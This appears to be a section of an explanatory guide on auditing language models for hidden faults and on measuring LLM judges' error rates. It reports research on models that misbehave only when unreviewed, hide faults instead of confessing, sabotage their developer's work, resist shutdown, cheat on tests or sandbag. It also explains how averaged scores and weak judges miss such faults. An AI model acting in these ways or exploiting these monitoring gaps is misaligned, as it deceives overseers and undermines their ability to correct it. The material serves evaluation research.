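Bloom's scenarios targeted faults that show up in many conversations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a harder case in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a different fault, such as failing to mention obvious dangers or leaving a task half done. Each fault appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the response.

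For each faulty model, the researchers trained a control to behave well whatever the system prompt said. The control is a stricter baseline than the original model because, like the faulty model, it received extra training, which can change a model in ways unrelated to the fault.

Kane and colleagues tried ten attacks on each model. Some started the model's response with the first words of an incriminating answer, and others asked the model to speak as a character other than an AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 100 responses per attack from each model and flagged the faulty models and the controls at indistinguishable rates. A probe can therefore pass a test like Bloom's and still miss a similar fault that depends on a condition missing from the probe's scenarios.

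Kane and colleagues instead trained a small part of each model, usually 3% to 25% of the adjustable parameters, on blatant examples of the suspected fault. Models that already had the fault picked up the behaviour faster than their controls. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger but needs some way to fine-tune the model. The team has not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

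### AuditBench and models that don't confess

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three of the teams found it. A human team can do this only once with a given model, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead and built 56 models with known faults for it to examine.

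Researchers installed 14 faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations. For each fault, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on synthetic documents that described it. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them all not to confess. The milder version of this training used answers rewritten so that they did not reveal the fault. The stronger version, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the two ways of installing each fault with the two ways of suppressing confessions produced four models per fault, or 56 in total.

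The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each examination it had ten guesses at the fault and succeeded if any was right. Because this rule is generous and every model in the benchmark had a fault, the success rates are closer to sensitivity than to overall accuracy. They don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that has none.

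| What the investigator could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced into the model's answers, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts made with the default seeds | 30.9% |
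| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Success rates varied widely between the models. The investigator did best on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, averaging 51.3% success across tools. On models that had learned from conversations and received KTO, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but slightly lowered it on KTO-trained models. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

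Petri's low average is also a little misleading, because Petri and ordinary chat revealed different faults. The investigator identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and 17 without them. For excessive concern about animal welfare, the figures were 37 with the transcripts and 60 without. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so evaluators need to check a general collection of scenarios separately for each fault they care about.

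Sometimes the investigator received the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of the peppy model directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

Averaging scores can also hide evidence of sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with Petri's results on all of them. Three of the models would sabotage Anthropic's work, and two were benign. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but Petri's average scores and overall report revealed only the most blatant saboteur. The scores of individual transcripts almost always marked the sabotage correctly, but they made little difference to averages over thousands of transcripts because the benign models also behaved erratically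 at times.

All three saboteurs had clearly worse average scores than the production version of Sonnet 4.5, but so did the two benign models. If the researchers had used the production version as the baseline, the audit would have appeared to detect sabotage when it was largely detecting the side effects of extra training.

### Whether installed faults resemble natural ones

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue more generally that installing a fault often damages the rest of the model, which makes the model a poor stand-in for anything a company would release. They examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example when deciding whether to buy a car. On a scale where 100% means as good as the original model, these models scored 85.7% for chat quality. Their written reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, which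 means another model could usually tell it from the original's.

This is a problem for behavioural probes because the judge may flag a damaged model for sounding odd rather than for the fault itself. A control with similar training, like those of Kane and colleagues, reduces the risk. Tools that look inside a model have a further problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a single narrow goal leaves strong traces in a model's internal activity, probably much stronger than those left by ordinary training on varied data.

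Szablewski and colleagues showed that the way a model is given a quirk can greatly affect how well a tool identifies the quirk, even when models display it equally often. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time for models trained on the outputs of other quirky models. A probe that reads only text can't pick up internal traces, so this result applies to it less directly. Still, training methods also made a large difference to the chat-based audits in AuditBench.

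A fault can be easier or harder to find in a more damaged model. Wang and colleagues built models with biases in medical reasoning and examined their internal activity for signs of the bias. Models biased by patients' gender showed fewer signs when their chat quality was better preserved (a correlation of −0.40), while models biased by race showed more signs when their medical accuracy was better preserved (+0.49). These are only correlations, but they suggest that evaluators can't discount results from damaged models by a standard amount.

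Some of the damage is avoidable. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of on examples alone, and then blending the result with the original model:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × faulty model's weights

In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared about as often after *q* was lowered from 1 to 0.8, while blending brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original's. Researchers disagree about whether to add ordinary data to the training as another remedy. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends adding as much as possible, but Wang and colleagues found that ordinary chat data made the written reasoning less natural. Szablewski and colleagues found no reliable effect on how easily tools could identify a quirk.

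Even an unrealistic fault can expose a bad probe, which is the best reply to the objection. If a probe misses a fault that somebody installed openly and at a high rate, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a model whose fault might be rarer and subtler. A pass is weaker evidence. It shows that the scenarios can bring out this kind of behaviour and that the judge can recognise it, but the detection rate may not carry over to natural faults. Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend testing on models built in several ways, which at least shows how much the result depends on how the model was built.

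Evaluators can also use faults that nobody installed. Kane and colleagues tested their method on Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several turns, and on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Such faults are realistic by definition, but they have no matched baseline. For Gemma, the researchers had to use models from other developers as the baseline. For Qwen, they compared the known fault with behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, such as angry outbursts at the user.

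### Older models as a cheaper check

Anthropic suggests trying draft Petri scenarios on older models, which also relies on natural faults and requires no training. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet misbehaves in a draft scenario and the judge flags it, the scenario can elicit misbehaviour and the judge can recognise at least one form of it. If several older models known to misbehave all behave well in the scenario, the draft probably needs work. The check doesn't measure sensitivity cleanly, because an older model differs from a newer one in much more than a single fault.

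This check also doesn't show that a newer model will treat the scenario as real. Gupta and colleagues ran Bloom on 16 models and found recurring signs of test awareness in only four: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. An older model may be fooled by a scenario that these four would recognise as a test.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) describe a scenario where this seems likely. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 for a test of whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, because it had often done so in earlier tests. They then showed Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from the audit and one from real use, and asked which was the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost always chose correctly, even when the auditor had real system prompts and tools. Making the scenario more detailed raised its error rate to 15.0%,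 and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. Picking out a test from a pair is easier than noticing one unprompted, so these figures don't show how often Sonnet 4.5 would have recognized the test while taking it.

More realistic audits don't necessarily change a model's behaviour. In a set of coding tasks with impossible tests, using real materials raised the share of audits that passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 still cheated about as often, and the older Sonnet 3.7 may have cheated slightly more. This result covers only one kind of task, and most of the audits were still recognisable as tests.

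Newer models may also fail in ways that older ones don't. Catching an older model that cheats openly shows only that a judge can recognise open cheating. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more trouble with models that deliberately do slightly worse work and disguise this as honest error. Each transcript may look innocent on its own, so evaluators might have to compare average performance across many tasks, which their automated auditor does not yet do effectively.

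## Choosing a judge and measuring its errors

Testing a judge on a known-fault model can show that it recognises a failure at least some of the time, but not how many failures it misses in other models or how many acceptable transcripts it flags. Judges differ greatly in both respects. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 responses to attempted jailbreaks, half from Llama-2-7B and half from Llama-3-8B. One evaluator searched for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a successful attack. Three were safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different judging prompts.

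The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes came from the same 520 Llama-3 responses. A human annotator put the rate at 5.0% for Llama-3 and 4.2% for Llama-2, a difference of four responses that could easily be chance. But the HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 weaker (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation model rated Llama-3 weaker (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the moderation model's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

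All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful. When the researchers tried a much more effective attack, the measured success rate rose by 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the evaluator. So a rough judge may be good enough to detect a change of that size, but not to rank two models that are a few points apart.

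### Criteria, errors and cutoffs

Some evaluators disagreed because they applied different criteria. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand their victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation model flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. We can't say which verdict is wrong without a definition of harm. The moderation model also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed were answers to misinformation requests.

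Other disagreements were plain errors. The moderation model read the response without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. These false flags made up most of its 7.7%.

The score cutoff can matter just as much. One GPT-4o judge rated responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published work. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10 but gave nearly all its scores at the two ends, so its success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cutoff.

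The human labels are also open to dispute, because they all come from one person, the paper's first author. Under her written criterion, instructions for weapons or hacking counted as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would run, but may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Another annotator's labels might have changed the error rates for all eight evaluators, but would not have changed where the evaluators disagreed with each other.

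Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator model. The review covers papers in major venues that describe themselves as red teaming, so it may not represent company reports. Still, researchers who borrow a judge prompt are probably also adopting a definition of harm.

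Leaving the definition to the judge is especially risky for subtler harms. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether GPT-4o mini's responses were safe. The judges were fairly close on violence and similar topics. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges called far fewer unsafe.

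### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often justify a judge by how frequently it agrees with people. Wan and colleagues' counts show how little this can mean when failures are rare:

| Evaluator | Harmful responses caught, of 48 | False flags, of 992 harmless responses | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 97.8% |
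| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 97.4% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 92.3% |

Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier agreed with the annotator almost equally often, but one caught 94% of the harmful responses and the other caught 56%. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotator 95.4% of the time, more often than the moderation model did.

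Cohen's kappa partly solves this problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The best of the eight evaluators, a GPT-4o judge with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict, scored 0.81, and the moderation model scored 0.21. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an extreme case when they translated responses on regulated advice into five languages. A judge called Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected score was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every response the same label.

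Kappa still combines missed failures and false flags in one number. An evaluator choosing a judge needs to know the rate of each, because their consequences differ. If people will read every flagged transcript, a few extra false flags are acceptable in exchange for catching more failures. If the evaluator reports the flagged rate without that review, false flags can easily outnumber correct ones when the failure is rare.

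### A judge's accuracy depends on the model it judges

The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 (77%), but only 10 of the 26 from Llama-3 (38%). The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 16 Llama-3 responses it missed, 14 were answers to misinformation requests. A judge can therefore do well on one model and badly on another because the models fail in different ways.

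*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a larger test of this problem, with 6,642 human labels, four models under test and four specialised safety judges. For the main comparison, the researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. When the models received harmful requests without an attack, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

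A different cutoff would not have helped much. The researchers measured how well the scores from one judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless responses across all possible cutoffs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. The average of several judges' scores did not clearly match human ratings either, since judges can share errors.

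The "coin flip" in the title describes unusually hard cases, though. To save labour, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People considered 1,437 of these harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%). StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged every harmless response in the set, and the four judges tested would probably do better on ordinary harmless responses. The set also excludes harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the results are weak evidence of how many harmful responses judges miss. They are better evidence that judges' accuracy varies between the models under test, because the researchers filtered every model's responses in the same way.

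### Long lists of rules make judges more lenient

Evaluators can save money by asking a judge to check many rules in one call, but this may change the verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one scenario, a user asks whether it is safe to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The response says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the user to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

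In nearly all such inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient when the rule was part of a list. The problem grew with the length of the list for every judge tested. Clearer rules and additional training for the judge helped, but prompting it to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

An evaluator who is worried about missed failures should therefore give the judge one rule per call. This has a cost beyond the extra calls. If each of 57 separate checks wrongly flags 1% of acceptable transcripts, and the errors are independent, an acceptable transcript has a chance of

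1 − 0.99^57 ≈ 44%

of receiving at least one false flag. Liao and colleagues also compared judges with themselves, not with human labels, so the stricter verdict is not necessarily the right one. For a probe aimed at one kind of failure, the sensible choice is to check only the rules that define this failure, each in its own call. The evaluator should then validate the judge in exactly that format, because error rates measured on single rules may not hold for a list.

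### Validating a judge against human labels

Validation begins with a written criterion that specifies what counts as a failure and how to treat borderline cases. If a rule is vague, judges can disagree even when they all read the same wording. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which five models judged 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that rewriting ambiguous rules made verdicts more consistent. A simple way to test a draft criterion is to have two people apply it to the same 20 or so transcripts, then rewrite it wherever they disagree.

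The evaluator then draws transcripts for labelling from every model under test, including some that the judge did not flag. Labelling flagged transcripts lets the evaluator measure how many flags are correct, but failures the judge missed can be found only in the unflagged ones. For example, in the batch where the quality gate at Zhang's company flagged nothing, people found the 23 defects by reading conversations that had passed.

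If the evaluator samples flagged transcripts more heavily, the calculation has to allow for it. The judge in the earlier table flagged 575 of 10,000 transcripts, including 80 of the 100 real failures. Suppose people label 200 flagged transcripts and 200 unflagged ones. On average, they will find about 28 real failures among the flagged transcripts and 0.42 among the unflagged. Simply pooling the labels would give a sensitivity of about 98%. To get the right answer, the evaluator has to scale each group back to its full size:

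- Flagged: 28 × 575 ÷ 200 ≈ 80 failures
- Unflagged: 0.42 × 9,425 ÷ 200 ≈ 20 failures

This gives the true sensitivity of 80% only on average. About two times in three, the 200 unflagged transcripts will contain no failures, and the judge will appear to have caught every failure. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, or 141 missed failures among the 9,425. The sensitivity could then be as low as 80 ÷ (80 + 141), or 36%.

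When failures are rare, it is often more practical to measure the judge's sensitivity where they are common, such as on models with known faults or in settings that strongly induce the failure. These failures must resemble those of the model under test, or the measured sensitivity won't apply to it. Another option is to label more of the unflagged transcripts that look suspicious, such as those with scores just below the cutoff, and scale up the failure count from that group separately.

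People should label without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model under test. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which tends to pull the labels towards that verdict and make the judge look better than it is. Having a second person label some of the transcripts also helps. *A Coin Flip for Safety* required outside labellers to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers then rechecked 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with the label on whether the response was harmful in 95% of them.

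Finally, the evaluator calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals. The evaluator can test several candidate judges on the same labels, which requires only extra judge calls. Some candidates should ideally be unrelated to the models under test, since a judge may favour models from its own family.

### Bloom's check of eleven judges

Gupta and colleagues compared 11 candidate judges for Bloom on 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the human put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale. Its few large disagreements involved highly technical transcripts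 or borderline behaviour and showed no systematic pattern.

Forty transcripts are enough to reject a poor judge but too few to choose confidently between good ones. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for the top two judges' correlations overlap, running from 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and from 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, so a judge could be very poor at recognising one behaviour and still have a high overall correlation. The researchers had also refined their prompts by studying these two judges' mistakes, which probably helped both rank at the top.

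A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. A judge that scored every transcript two points lower than the human did would have a perfect rank correlation. But with Bloom's cutoff of 7, it would miss every failure that deserved a 7 or an 8.

Measuring a judge's error rates takes more labels than a rough check of this kind. If 20 of 40 transcripts were real failures and a judge caught 18, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 real failures, and measuring a specificity of 98% to within one point takes about 750 acceptable transcripts.

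Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, with perhaps ten transcripts of each type, to get rough error rates. In the notation of a judge that flags failures, the best ratio is approximately

acceptable ÷ failing = (1 ÷ flagged rate − 1) × √(false-positive rate ÷ miss rate)

where the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. For a flagged rate of 5.5%, a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, this comes to nearly eight acceptable transcripts for every failure. A random sample from a model that fails 4% of the time would contain 24 acceptable transcripts for every failure, so it usually pays to look for additional failures to label.

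### Correcting the flagged rate

Once the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a short calculation recovers the true failure rate. It starts from the earlier formula for the flagged rate, with 1 − specificity in place of the false-positive rate:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

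and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges. The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the judge tells failures from acceptable transcripts. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both at the same rate. No correction is possible when it is 0.

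Correcting for the judge's errors can change which of two models looks safer. For example, a judge might have a specificity of 0.98 on both models but be much better at detecting Model A's failures than Model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 4% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Correct flags | 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.60% | 0.06 × 0.5 = 3.00% |
| False flags | 0.96 × 0.02 = 1.92% | 0.94 × 0.02 = 1.88% |
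| Flagged rate | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Corrected rate | (0.0552 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88 = 4% | (0.0488 − 0.02) ÷ 0.48 = 6% |

Model B fails 1.5 times as often as Model A, but the judge flags it less often. Collecting more transcripts won't help, because it only makes the estimates of the flagged rates more precise, and those rates are wrong.

Using the same correction for both models doesn't fix the order either. With the average sensitivity of 0.7, the formula gives 5.2% for Model A and 4.2% for Model B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 0.6 to 0.9 points. A shared correction always has this effect because dividing both rates by the same J widens the gap without changing the order.

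The same thing happens with real data from the HarmBench classifier. Across both Llama models, it caught 27 of 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 of 992 harmless ones. Using these combined error rates to correct each model's harmful-response rate raises it from 4.4% to 6.9% for Llama-2 and from 1.9% to 2.4% for Llama-3. The annotator's figures were 4.2% and 5.0%, so the shared correction makes the comparison between the models worse than no correction.

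*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Under one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and a shared correction widened the gap to 33 points. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A second judge produced the same reversal.

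Separate corrections removed the confident wrong answer, but the results were almost uninformative. With Mistral Large, the confidence interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such a case rather than looking for the formula that gives the nicest result. The test used exam questions with known answers rather than safety tests, but the arithmetic is the same.

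Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before applying the same correction to them. A shared correction can still be wrong after this check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind the other model.

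### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Uncertainty in the judge's error rates carries over to the corrected failure rate, and uncertainty in specificity usually matters most when failures are rare. If the judge passes 98 of 100 acceptable transcripts, its false-positive rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. For Model A's flagged rate of 5.5%, the corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from below zero to almost 6%.

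Negative rates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated specificity from 94 labels and set any negative result to zero. When a rate is set to zero this way, false flags alone could explain the flagged rate, but the model may still sometimes fail.

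Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows where the uncertainty comes from. With *t* for the true rate, *f* for the flagged rate, *n* for the number of judged transcripts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the numbers of labelled acceptable and failing transcripts, it is

variance ≈ [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] ÷ J²

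Only the first term shrinks as the judge reads more transcripts. Dividing by J² also means that a weak judge increases the variance, which quadruples when J is halved.

If the judge scored 10,000 transcripts per model, and people labelled 1,000 acceptable and 100 failing transcripts for each, the standard error would be about 0.6 points for Model A and 1.2 for Model B. The true difference of two points would be about 1.5 standard errors, too little to establish which model is worse. If people instead labelled 1,100 random transcripts from each model and the evaluator ignored the judge, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, so using the judge makes the comparison less certain in this example, even with 20,000 judged transcripts.

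This happens partly because the correction uses the labels only to measure the judge. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses them as direct evidence about the failure rate. In its simplest form, the estimate is

flagged rate in the unlabelled transcripts + (human failure rate − judge's flagged rate, both in the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge flags 4.9% of Model B's transcripts. In a random sample of 500, people find 30 failures (6.0%) and the judge flags 24 transcripts (4.8%). The estimated failure rate is 4.9 + 6.0 − 4.8, or 6.1%. A refined version of this method, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

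The choice between the methods depends partly on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs a random labelled sample from the same model and test conditions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An evaluator who has deliberately collected extra failures should therefore use the Rogan–Gladen correction or weight the labels to match the test.

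### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, the best unbiased method of combining its verdicts with human labels can at most double the value of those labels. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge, even if it reads millions of transcripts.

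In a safety test, a judge is "no more accurate" than the model under test if it gives the wrong verdict at least as often as the model fails. That can easily happen when failures are rare. The judge in the earlier table was wrong on 515 of 10,000 transcripts, while the model failed in 100.

The limit comes from the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most

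1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ*² = J² × *t*(1 − *t*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *f*)]

Dorner and colleagues show that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half under their condition, which gives the factor of two. For the judge in the table, J is 0.75, the true rate is 1% and the flagged rate is 5.75%, so *ρ*² is only about 0.10 and the factor is 1.11. With this judge, 1,000 human labels are about as useful as 1,110 without it.

A better judge can exceed the limit. If it makes half as many errors as the model has failures, the maximum factor is four. The judge is wrong on 2.3% of Model A's transcripts, while Model A fails on 4%, and the judge's factor is 2.3. For Model B, the same judge's factor is only 1.4.

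In experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found that judges saved labels by a factor of more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. A newer judge will save more labels only if it is considerably better at recognising failures than the model under test is at avoiding them. That is possible when a failure is easy to check, for example when a transcript shows that a model deleted a file and then denied it.

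The proof also covers only unbiased methods that choose transcripts for labelling at random. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias to get a steadier estimate. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels support. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that also grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If the true error rates lie outside the permitted range, the method will give a biased answer.

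These limitations don't make a judge less useful for finding failures. The judge in the table adds little to the human labels for estimating how common failures are, but someone who reads only the 575 transcripts it flagged will find 80 of the 100 failures.

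## Judges related to the model under test

The judge with the best measured error rates may be closely related to a model under test, or even be the same model. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, and *family preference* is its tendency to favour its developer's other models. Either can make the wrong model win a comparison of answers. In a safety evaluation, a judge may overlook failures in related models that it would flag in other models.

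Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to self-preference, as *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Also in 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause of self-preference: judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues extended the finding of self-preference to model families.

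### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four families of open-weight models. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders. This produced 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge scored its own text, so any favouritism was towards another model in its family.

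Each comparison shares out one point of support between two answers, so an average family gets 50%. The obvious way to measure a judge's bias is to compare the support it gives its own family with the support it gives the others. But a judge whose relatives write the best answers ought to prefer them. In simplified form,

support = 50% + strength of the answering family + this judge's extra support for it

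and the obvious measure mixes the last two terms. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, which cancels the strength term.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference, in points | Obvious measure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
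| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The Qwen judge was no more biased toward its related models than the Yi judge was. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair if bias is measured by the share of support each judge gave its related models, but Qwen's related models were better. The Yi judge gave its related models slightly less than half of the support, while the other judges rated them much lower.

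The average preference was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Llama's figure is the least secure, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0. The average also depends heavily on the panel of judges, and falls to 3.7 points without Qwen.

The judges also picked different winners in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. A judge that chose its preferred answer with the same probability *p* in either order would reverse itself in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, which is never more than half. So the Gemma judge was often choosing by position rather than content. Awuni and colleagues scored reversed pairs as ties, which removes this effect but can also hide real family preference.

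### Why judges might favour their relatives

Awuni and colleagues also measured the probability each judge assigned to the opening of each answer. On average, judges assigned the words in answers from models in their own family about twice the probability they assigned to the words in other answers. Adding this measure to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length reduced the coefficient for shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

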